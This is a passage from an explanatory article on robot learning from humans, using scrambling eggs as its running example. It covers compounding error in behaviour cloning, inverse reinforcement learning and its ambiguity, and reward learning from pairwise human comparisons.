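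Even so, copying can fail badly. The main result concerns simple policies, meaning smooth ones that depend only on the current state and either involve no randomness or add the same kind of noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which some algorithm can bring the training error down to a small amount δ. But for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected execution error of at least

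constant × 1.05ᴴ × δ

until the error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It makes no difference how the algorithm uses the recordings. The result covers behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning from recorded data, and methods that first infer the demonstrator's goal, provided they don't practise in the environment. If the system isn't stable without feedback, the factor can be as bad as 2ᴴ, and in problems with enough dimensions no type of policy escapes it.

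The proof relies on two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own system steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings from the two look identical, because the experts never stray in the one direction that would reveal the difference. For one choice of the constants, each step multiplies an error in that hidden direction by

1.4 + a in the first system, or a − 0.9 in the second

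where *a* is the strength of the policy's response to the error. The first expert uses *a* = −1.4 and the second uses *a* = 0.9, and each wipes out the error in a single step. The learner has to pick *a* without knowing which system it has. The two factors always differ by 2.3, so whatever the choice, one of them has a size of at least 1.15. At that rate an error of one millimetre would pass a metre in 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep either system steady, but it wouldn't match the recordings. The initial error comes from another region of the problem, where the expert's actions follow a curve too complicated to learn exactly from a limited number of examples.

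In a simulation of such a problem, the cloned policy's execution error rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. An engineer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought the robot was improving. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy because the stable system damped their effects.

These are worst cases built for a proof, and scrambling eggs may be less difficult. There are also ways to limit the errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions before taking a new observation. In a stable system, errors shrink during each chunk. Another is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action. Its randomness can vary with the situation, and a toy example suggests why that could help. If a policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between *a* = −1.4 and *a* = 0.9, one lucky toss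 removes the error, and the chance of ten unlucky tosses in a row is below one in a thousand. In the simulations, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and chunking improved them further. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Even plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

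Robot builders were already using action chunking and varied demonstrations because they seemed to help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows when each one helps.

If the system is stable without feedback, fairly short chunks keep the execution error within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task. Predicting a chunk without carrying it out doesn't help. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On a simulated running robot that lacked this stability, chunking was disastrous.

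For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing the demonstrations. The machine carries out a slightly altered version of the action the expert chose, but the recording keeps the original action. The data then contains small mishaps and the right responses to them. When half the recordings are disturbed and half are clean, the execution error is at most proportional to the task's length times the training error. In simulated tests, this method did about as well as DAgger, and the expert had to provide data only once.

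Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a built-in controller drives the arm towards the commanded position and corrects small deviations. The controller can bring back a spatula that is knocked a centimetre off course, but not egg that has been pushed over the rim of the pan. Adding random noise to a demonstrator's movements beside a hot pan also has drawbacks, and Zhang and colleagues accept that such noise may not suit very dexterous work.

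### Kitchen robots that learned by copying

The best reply to all this theory is that imitation-trained robots do work in kitchens. Fu and colleagues trained their robot on 20 to 50 demonstrations of each task. They also mixed in 825 recordings of unrelated jobs, such as tearing paper towels, from similar arms fixed to a table. The table gives success rates for four tasks, from 20 trials each except for the shrimp, which had five:

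| Task | Demonstrations | With the extra recordings | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe up spilled wine | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Put a pot in a cabinet | 50 | 85% | 85% |
| Rinse a pan | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Cook and serve a shrimp | 20 | 40% | 20% |

The robot did more than replay a recording, since replay alone never completed a whole task. The extra recordings used for the pan task came from different jobs, yet the robot learned enough precision from them to turn on a small, shiny tap. It was weakest at cooking, where it had trouble flipping the shrimp and tipping it into a white bowl on a white table. Fu and colleagues attribute this trouble to the small number of demonstrations. Across the steps that needed precision, compounding error appeared to be the main cause of failure.

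By August 2026, general kitchen tasks had become more manageable for robots. *GlanceWAM* (2026) presents a model trained first on internet video and then on 50 robot demonstrations of each task. It succeeded in 72.2% of attempts across the 24 tasks of RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. On real robots, it succeeded in 79.2% of attempts at tasks that included stacking cups and removing the cap from a cup.

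Recent robots still struggle with precise or long jobs, however they learned. *SLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 68.4% on 24 RoboCasa tasks, but the rate varied widely between tasks. It was 97.3% for closing a drawer, 49.3% for turning on a stove and 22.7% for turning it off. *Vela* (2026) describes a task closer to scrambling eggs, in which a real two-armed robot made an egg cake in four stages, beginning with ladling batter into the pan. Its success rate averaged 67.5% across the stages, with ten trials of each. If failures at different stages are independent, the robot would complete all four in a row at most 21% of the time.

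Compounding error therefore remains a problem, but it no longer prevents a robot from copying a human cook. More demonstrations, corrections and predicting actions in chunks all reduce it. Dry-AIREC succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, which suggests that these methods can reduce it a good deal for one dish in one kitchen, at least by a loose standard of success.

### No better than the teacher

Both bounds above limit how much worse the robot can do than its demonstrator, so even with no errors they guarantee only that it will cook as well as the person who taught it. The loss reaches zero when the robot copies the demonstrator exactly, including any mistakes that burn the edges. The robot can sometimes smooth out a demonstrator's random slips by learning the average of many attempts. But it can't search for a better way to fold the egg, because the loss contains no information about which of two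 eggs is better. The demonstrator also usually works through a remote-controlled arm, so the robot may be copying someone who is cooking worse than usual. Fu and colleagues relied on two expert operators, and they list the robot's inability to improve by itself yet among their system's limitations.

People may not even want a robot to copy them faithfully. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator. On a later visit, they rode as passengers in simulated self-driving cars with four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale wobbles.

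Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style people thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style.

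The participants in this small study were young, used a simulator that didn't move, and could choose only among the driving styles on offer. Their preference also varied with the task, and on one task the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Still, Basu and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven.

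Someone who always overcooks their eggs may still like them soft. Better steering and more recordings would only make the robot copy the overcooking more accurately. Asking the person to choose between two plates of eggs, one soft and one firm, would reveal the preference at once.

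## Can the robot work out the goal by watching?

A robot that copies a cook's movements doesn't learn why she makes them. If it could infer that she stirs to keep the curds soft, it could aim for soft curds with a different arm or in a different pan, where her movements might be useless. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) attempts this kind of inference by looking for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. The robot then trains on that reward.

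IRL also makes compounding error less of a threat than in plain copying, because a robot that practises with an inferred reward encounters its own mistakes during training. The robot may cook better than its teacher if her lapses are random and the reward captures her goal.

Ng and Russell (2000) gave an early treatment of this question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and supplying a reward for an artificial agent. They also thought that a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. For example, "keep the curds soft" is a short instruction that makes sense in any kitchen, while the joint angles that achieve it fill a long table and change with the pan.

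### Which rewards fit the cook's choices?

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards would make an observed policy the best one available. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the reward *R* depends only on the state, and that the cook always does the same thing in the same state. In Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the condition has roughly this form:

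(P_c(s) − P_a(s)) × (I − γP_c)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0, for every state *s* and every other action *a*

P_c(s) lists the probability of each next state after the cook's action, and P_a(s) does the same for the alternative. The rest of the formula, (I − γP_c)⁻¹R, gives each state's value, the total discounted reward from there on if the cook carries on as usual. So the states that follow the cook's action must be, on average, at least as valuable as those that follow the alternative.

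A pan with two states, soft and brown, makes this concrete. Stirring keeps soft egg soft, resting turns it brown, and brown egg stays brown. The cook always stirs. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying soft forever is worth R(soft) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10 × R(soft), and staying brown is worth 10 × R(brown). The condition becomes

10 × R(soft) − 10 × R(brown) ≥ 0

A reward of 1 for soft and 0 for brown passes this test, as does 0 for soft and −1 for brown, or 0 for both. The all-zero reward passes in every problem because it makes the left-hand side zero whatever the cook does. It makes all behaviour equally good, including burning the egg. Komanduru and Honorio's geometric analysis shows that if any reward makes the cook's actions strictly the best, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

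Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for breaking ties. Among the rewards that pass, choose the one that maximises

(sum over states of the cook's lead over the next-best action) − λ × (sum of the sizes of the rewards)

with a cap on how large any single reward can be. The first part favours rewards under which the cook's choices matter a great deal. The second favours simple rewards with many zeros, and λ sets how strongly. In the two-state pan with a cap of 1, any λ below 10 gives soft egg 1 and brown egg −1. With λ above 10, the penalty outweighs the lead and the answer is zero for both again. The rule gives a definite answer, but part of that answer comes from the engineer's choice of λ and the cap. The cook's behaviour only established that soft is no worse than brown.

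### Allowing for mistakes

Real cooks are inconsistent. If the cook stirs the eggs on Monday but lets them rest at the same stage on Tuesday, Ng and Russell's condition allows only rewards under which both actions are equally good.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated behaviour as a matter of probability instead. They describe each trajectory by its features, such as the number of left turns on a drive, and score it by a weighted sum of them. When the effects of actions are predictable, the probability that a person follows a particular trajectory is

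P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out probabilities that still match the average features of the demonstrations. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares those averages with the ones its current weights predict. If the demonstrators make fewer left turns than predicted, it lowers the weight on left turns, and it repeats this until the two match.

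Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 features, which counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average. This was a modest gain over predicting the fastest route from road speeds, which achieved 72.4%. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the test could only measure how well the method predicted routes.

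An alternative applies the exponential to single actions:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A high β describes a careful person, and a β of zero describes one who chooses at random. Researchers call people who follow either formula Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. If three equally good routes lead to a restaurant and two of them begin with the same turn, the trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version gives the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two turns. According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a variant of the trajectory approach called maximum causal entropy IRL was the most popular form of IRL by 2022.

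### One cook and three possible goals

Noise in the model doesn't remove the ambiguity. For example, a cook might use a thin pan on a hot ring, where egg that sits still turns brown and tough within seconds. If she stirs, the spatula keeps moving, the curds stay soft and nothing browns. If she doesn't, she loses all three. The robot can detect each of these features and has to find a weight for each.

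The cook stirs in 19 of 20 recordings, so under the maximum-entropy formula, stirring must score ln(19 ÷ 1), or about 2.9 points, more than resting. But the three features (moving the spatula, soft curds and the absence of browning) always occur together, so the recordings determine only the sum of their weights. The robot could put all 2.9 points on any one of them and predict the cook's behaviour equally well.

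Now the robot moves to a heavy pan over a low flame, where nothing browns. It considers three plans, and the table gives their scores under each goal:

| Plan in the heavy pan | Keep the spatula moving | Keep the curds soft | Avoid browning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir for ten minutes, until the egg is dry crumbs | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Fold now and then, and stop early | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Leave the egg alone until it is rubbery | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

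A robot that learned to keep the spatula moving makes crumbs. One that learned to keep the curds soft cooks the egg as she would have wanted. One that learned to avoid browning has no reason to prefer one plan over another, and might well leave the egg alone. If the algorithm happened to weight the three features equally, the robot would fold the egg, but folding would score only 2.2 points, compared with 2.0 for stirring for ten minutes.

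A thousand more recordings with the thin pan would still fit all three goals equally well, but a few with the heavy pan would distinguish between them, because the cook would fold the egg and stop early.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot keeps using the thin pan. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) models the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. A robot that matches the expert's average features then earns as much reward as she does, whatever the true weights are. This guarantees that the robot cooks as well as she does in her own kitchen, but behaviour cloning can already do that fairly well. The case for IRL depends on the new pan, where the weights do matter.

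### A slow cook who seems to like brown edges

Another invented cook dislikes brown edges but usually reacts too slowly to prevent them, so the edges brown in 16 of his 20 recordings. A robot that assumes he is Boltzmann-rational, and that he could have kept the edges clean each time, infers that brown edges are worth ln(16 ÷ 4), or about 1.4 points, more to him than clean ones.

A robot that maximises the inferred reward then does worse than a cloned policy. The clone would brown the edges about 80% of the time, as the cook does, but the robot would brown them every time because it treats the four clean eggs as mistakes.

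Lowering β to allow for a clumsier cook doesn't help. The inferred difference is 1.4 ÷ β, which stays positive and grows as β falls, so a clumsier cook appears to like brown edges even more. More recordings only make the robot surer of its mistake, because the formula allows for random errors, whereas slowness causes the same kind of error in every egg. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) say that methods that maximise the likelihood of the data tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when the demonstrators should have done something else.

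The engineer could tell the robot that the cook needs four seconds to react. The robot would then no longer treat clean edges as an option the cook had turned down. But the engineer would first have to learn about the delay. It would be better if the robot could work out from the recordings both what the cook wants and how he falls short of it.

### Why the recordings can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't provide both answers. They divide a person into a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's skill, biases and slow reactions. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy:

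p(R) = π

The robot observes the person's policy π and has to recover the planner *p* and the reward *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward fits, because for any *R* there is a planner that turns it into π.

They give three degenerate pairs, so called because they fit the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing about it. A further pair reverses the true explanation. The last column of the table shows what a robot would do if it adopted the reward in each pair and maximised it well:

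| Planner | Reward | The robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always acts as the cook does | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the cook does, 0 for anything else | Copies the cook |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the cook does, 0 for anything else | Avoids doing what the cook does |
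| The cook's true planner, applied to the negative of the reward | The negative of the cook's true reward | Seeks out brown, tough egg |

The reversed pair fits the cook's behavior because the two minus signs cancel. A cook who wants soft egg and is fairly good at getting what he wants behaves exactly like one who wants tough egg and is equally good at getting the opposite of what he wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these odd pairs by preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a pair can also produce the policy with one more short step, applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines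 of code, so it is almost as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a complete and reasonable account of a person whose length could be measured. The proofs about the other pairs assume a programming language in which operations like changing a sign are short, as they are in most real languages.

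In their view, the robot needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. No amount of observation could supply these. People constantly make such assumptions about one another. Anyone who sees the slow cook wince at a brown edge concludes that he didn't want it, because they assume that wincing is a sign of displeasure. A robot without that assumption can't draw the same conclusion, and has to explain the wince along with the rest of his behaviour.

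Looking inside the person's head might help, but it would still require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. She would call in either case. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to assume that the variable named after the cards represented them.

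The theorem is less of a problem for robots in practice than in theory, because no engineer lets a robot consider every conceivable planner. Boltzmann-rationality requires better options to be more likely, so assuming it rules out the reversed pair. That is already a normative assumption, and the slow cook example shows the problems this causes when it is wrong. Learning from comparisons also needs a normative assumption, that people usually pick the clip they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann think there are options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming nothing. They mention as a promising start a method that begins with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic errors.

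### Watching in more than one kitchen

If the model of the cook is right, experiments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a learner can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible by choosing how the environment responds to actions and then observing the person in it. This takes surprisingly few experiments.

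Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a single environment leaves open. Their demonstrator is noisily rational, with a known noise level λ. Choose any function *v* that gives each state a number. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

produces exactly the observed policy π, and *v*(*s*) turns out to be the value of state *s*. The terms in *v* work like potential-based shaping, so they don't change which actions the person prefers.

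Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With five states and three actions, the reward has 15 numbers. The policy has three probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so it supplies only two independent numbers per state, or ten in total. The five numbers it leaves undetermined are the values of *v*.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy can determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. The second policy must be for the same reward, but with a different discount factor or in an environment that responds differently enough. This is the reason to show the robot a heavy pan as well as a thin one. Two almost identical pans would help much less, because small errors in the estimated policies would produce large errors in the reward.

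The robot doesn't always need to identify the reward fully. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

Recent work has tried to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, since each one takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which of several available environments the expert should demonstrate in next. It first goes through them all in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for transfer. In their experiments,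 this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In the egg example, the algorithm should soon stop requesting demonstrations with the thin pan, because more of them would reveal little that is useful.

Villin and colleagues' guarantees assume that the expert is noisily optimal, with a known noise level. If that assumption is wrong, the bound on the robot's error gains a term proportional to how far the expert falls short, and extra demonstrations don't remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar limit on the whole approach. A second pan can separate "keep the spatula moving" from "keep the curds soft", and it can count against a particular theory of the slow cook, for example if his edges stay clean over a low flame. But if the robot has to consider every possible planner, one of them will always explain the clean edges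 too.

### How wrong can the model of the cook be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 the rewards are nearly unrelated.

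If the robot has the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational cook, the error is harmless because it still infers a reward that ranks policies correctly. But if it has the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about how the environment responds to actions, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be less than 0.5 in distance from the true one, however small the mistake.

For the discount factor, the reason is the shaping term. Suppose the cook's discount factor is 0.99 and the robot assumes 0.98. Adding 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the cook's reward doesn't change his behaviour, so the robot infers the same reward with or without it. But at a discount factor of 0.98, the term doesn't fully cancel out and leaves 0.01 × Φ(next state) at every step. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward, and a single inferred reward can't be close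 to the cook's reward both with and without the shaping term.

Few cooks' real preferences contain an enormous shaping term, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid some of their negative results. It is hard to do this without also excluding the true reward. Some evidence suggests that the problem also arises outside worst cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors the learner doesn't know. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

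Skalse and Abate also show that two very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, so a small error in the estimated policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. A cook who slightly dislikes brown edges and one who slightly likes them both brown about half their eggs, and a few unlucky recordings could make the robot mistake one for the other. This mistake might matter less in a kitchen than it does on Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores how strong a preference is and counts reversing a slight one as a full error.

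People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy. Under that assumption, a beginner who burns the eggs at first and later makes them soft would appear to have mixed tastes.

Kim and colleagues have someone set a limit on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible score, instead of modeling the person's errors in detail. The method then keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the slow cook, who browns 80% of his eggs, loses at most 0.4 points per egg. Clean edges can then be worth up to 0.5 more than brown ones, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Brown edges could also be worth 1 point more than clean ones, because he would then lose only 0.2. Adding a quicker cook who browns 10% of her eggs and loses at most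 0.05 narrows the range. Brown edges can now be worth at most about 0.06 more than clean ones, because she would lose that amount on 90% of her eggs. Clean edges can still be worth up to 0.5 more.

The robot no longer has to conclude that the slow cook likes brown edges. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators vary enough, this approach can come close to the set of rewards that fit an ideal demonstrator, even when no real demonstrator is nearly optimal. But the declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they come from a person's judgement of the cooks and can't be inferred from the recordings. A reward that treats clean and brown edges alike also still fits, a problem Ng and Russell described 26 years ago. Kim and colleagues need extra rules to exclude it.

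### A cook who is trying to teach

All these methods treat the cook as someone the robot simply observes. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative IRL, which treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what the reward is, even if that means doing the task less well for the moment.

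Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn which parts of a map are valuable. An expert who is only doing the task goes straight to the best spot, and the robot learns little besides where that spot is. An expert who wants to teach visits several good spots, which is less efficient but gives the robot a better estimate of the whole map. The researchers conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews related evidence that an IRL algorithm estimated rewards better when demonstrators meant to show a task than when they meant only to do it.

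*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applies cooperative IRL to a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. The person wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot takes into account that she is trying to teach it, it infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear. With four possible recipes, cooperative IRL and ordinary IRL both did poorly when the simulated person was very erratic (β = 1). When she was less erratic (β = 2.5), cooperative IRL did about as well as ordinary IRL did with a perfectly rational person, and at β = 5 it did substantially better.

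The slow cook could teach this way. He might scrape the browned egg into the bin, or turn down the flame and start again, and either would be far more informative than another 20 ordinary breakfasts. But the robot has to know when he is teaching. If a ChefWorld cook pauses to answer the phone, a robot that interprets every pause as a message will start making soup by mistake. Cooperative IRL also doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes that the person is trying to be understood and is reasonably good at it.

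### Goals that nobody can demonstrate

Even with a perfect model of the cook, the robot could learn the goal by watching only if somebody could produce behaviour that reveals it. Christiano and colleagues pointed out this practical limit in 2017.

Scrambling eggs passes this test, since people can cook eggs in several pans and even spoil a few on purpose. But most of the methods above also assume the robot can already measure features such as softness. A hand-written reward requires the same measurements, which are difficult to make.

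The one-legged robot's backflip is a harder case. A person steering it through a control device would mostly produce falls, and if we assumed the operator was Boltzmann-rational, we would infer from 20 falls that they like falling. Kim and colleagues' approach would avoid that conclusion if someone declared the operator to be very bad at the task, but the limit on how badly the operator might perform would have to be so loose that it would rule out very few rewards. Changing the floor or the discount factor wouldn't help either, because the operator would still fall. Yet anyone watching could tell which of two attempts came closer to a backflip.

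## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

To train a robot on judgements such as "this attempt came closer to a backflip", an algorithm has to turn them into a number for every step the robot takes. Christiano and colleagues showed how to do this with large neural networks, but by 2017 other researchers had been training simpler agents on people's judgements for years. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who can help an athlete despite being unable to perform at the same level.

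### Earlier systems

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict these signals from the situation and the action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. When several actions pass before the trainer can react, TAMER spreads the credit for a key press over the last few.

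Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. The best methods without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone had also made part of the 2017 argument eight years earlier. They wrote that a robot may have too many motors for a person to steer through a simple interface, but that the person can still judge how well it behaves.

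TAMER predicted approval from a weighted sum of features that the researchers supplied, which limited it to fairly simple tasks. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. Both versions need someone to watch the agent as it learns, which is practical for 15 minutes but not for thousands of hours.

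Other researchers asked for comparisons instead of approval. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* for problems like controlling a swarm of robots, where an expert knows what the swarm should do but not how to reward each robot. The robot performs a complete run, and the expert says whether it was better than the best run so far. APRIL sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and scores a run by a weighted sum of the share of time spent in each cluster. It was tested on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, with a program ranking the runs in place of an expert. APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

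Christiano and colleagues describe APRIL's features as hand-coded, which is a little unfair because APRIL forms the clusters automatically. But a score based on shares of time ignores the order of events. Akrour and colleagues also acknowledge that a verdict on a whole run doesn't show which part the expert disliked.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short clips, usually ten steps long. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, and a simulated expert chose the one closer to the target behaviour. The shared starting state makes the comparison fair, but the system must be able to put the world into any chosen state. A simulator can do this, but a cook can't return a pan of egg to the moment before it set. The policies also relied on features the researchers chose by hand, and the largest policy had only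 100 adjustable numbers.

### Three processes at once

The 2017 method keeps the short clips but doesn't need resets or hand-chosen features. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model is written r̂ because it estimates the reward function *r*.

At the start, the policy has learned nothing and the robot moves more or less at random. People compare some clips of this flailing to give the reward model a first, rough idea of the goal. In the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Three processes then run at the same time:

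1. The robot acts, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected.

The processes don't wait for one another, which helps because they run at very different speeds. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question, while a simulated robot practises much faster than real time. According to OpenAI, the robot that learned to backflip accumulated about 70 hours of experience while using less than an hour of a person's time.

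As a result, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. A movement that earns 0.4 points before the reward model is refitted might earn 0.1 afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that had worked well with changing rewards in earlier research.

### From two clips to a loss

The reward model never receives a correct reward to copy. It receives only choices between clips, so the system needs a formula that links rewards to choices. The first step is to add up the predicted rewards over a clip of *k* steps:

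R = r̂(o₁, a₁) + r̂(o₂, a₂) + … + r̂(oₖ, aₖ)

If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so only the difference between the totals matters. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game in the same way.

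Suppose Dry-AIREC, the egg-scrambling robot, learned like this. It records a step every 0.4 seconds, so a two-second clip has five steps. In clip 1, it folds soft curds, and the reward model gives the steps 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 2.0. In clip 2, it scrapes at browning egg and earns 0.1 at each step, for a total of 0.5. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

exp(2.0) ÷ (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

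The person then answers, and the system measures how far the prediction was from the answer with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[μ₁ × log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The logarithm is natural. The numbers μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and ½ each for a tie. If the person says they can't tell, the system discards the pair. The total loss is the sum over all the recorded comparisons, and training adjusts the reward model to minimize it.

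If the person prefers the soft curds, as predicted, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If they prefer the scraping, it is −log 0.18 = 1.70. The unexpected answer also produces a larger gradient on the gap between the totals, with size 0.82 compared with 0.18 for the expected answer. A tie gives a loss of 0.95, which would fall to 0.69 if the totals were equal, so training on ties pulls the totals together. It would be wrong to treat a pair the person can't judge as a tie, because one of the two may be better in a way they couldn't see.

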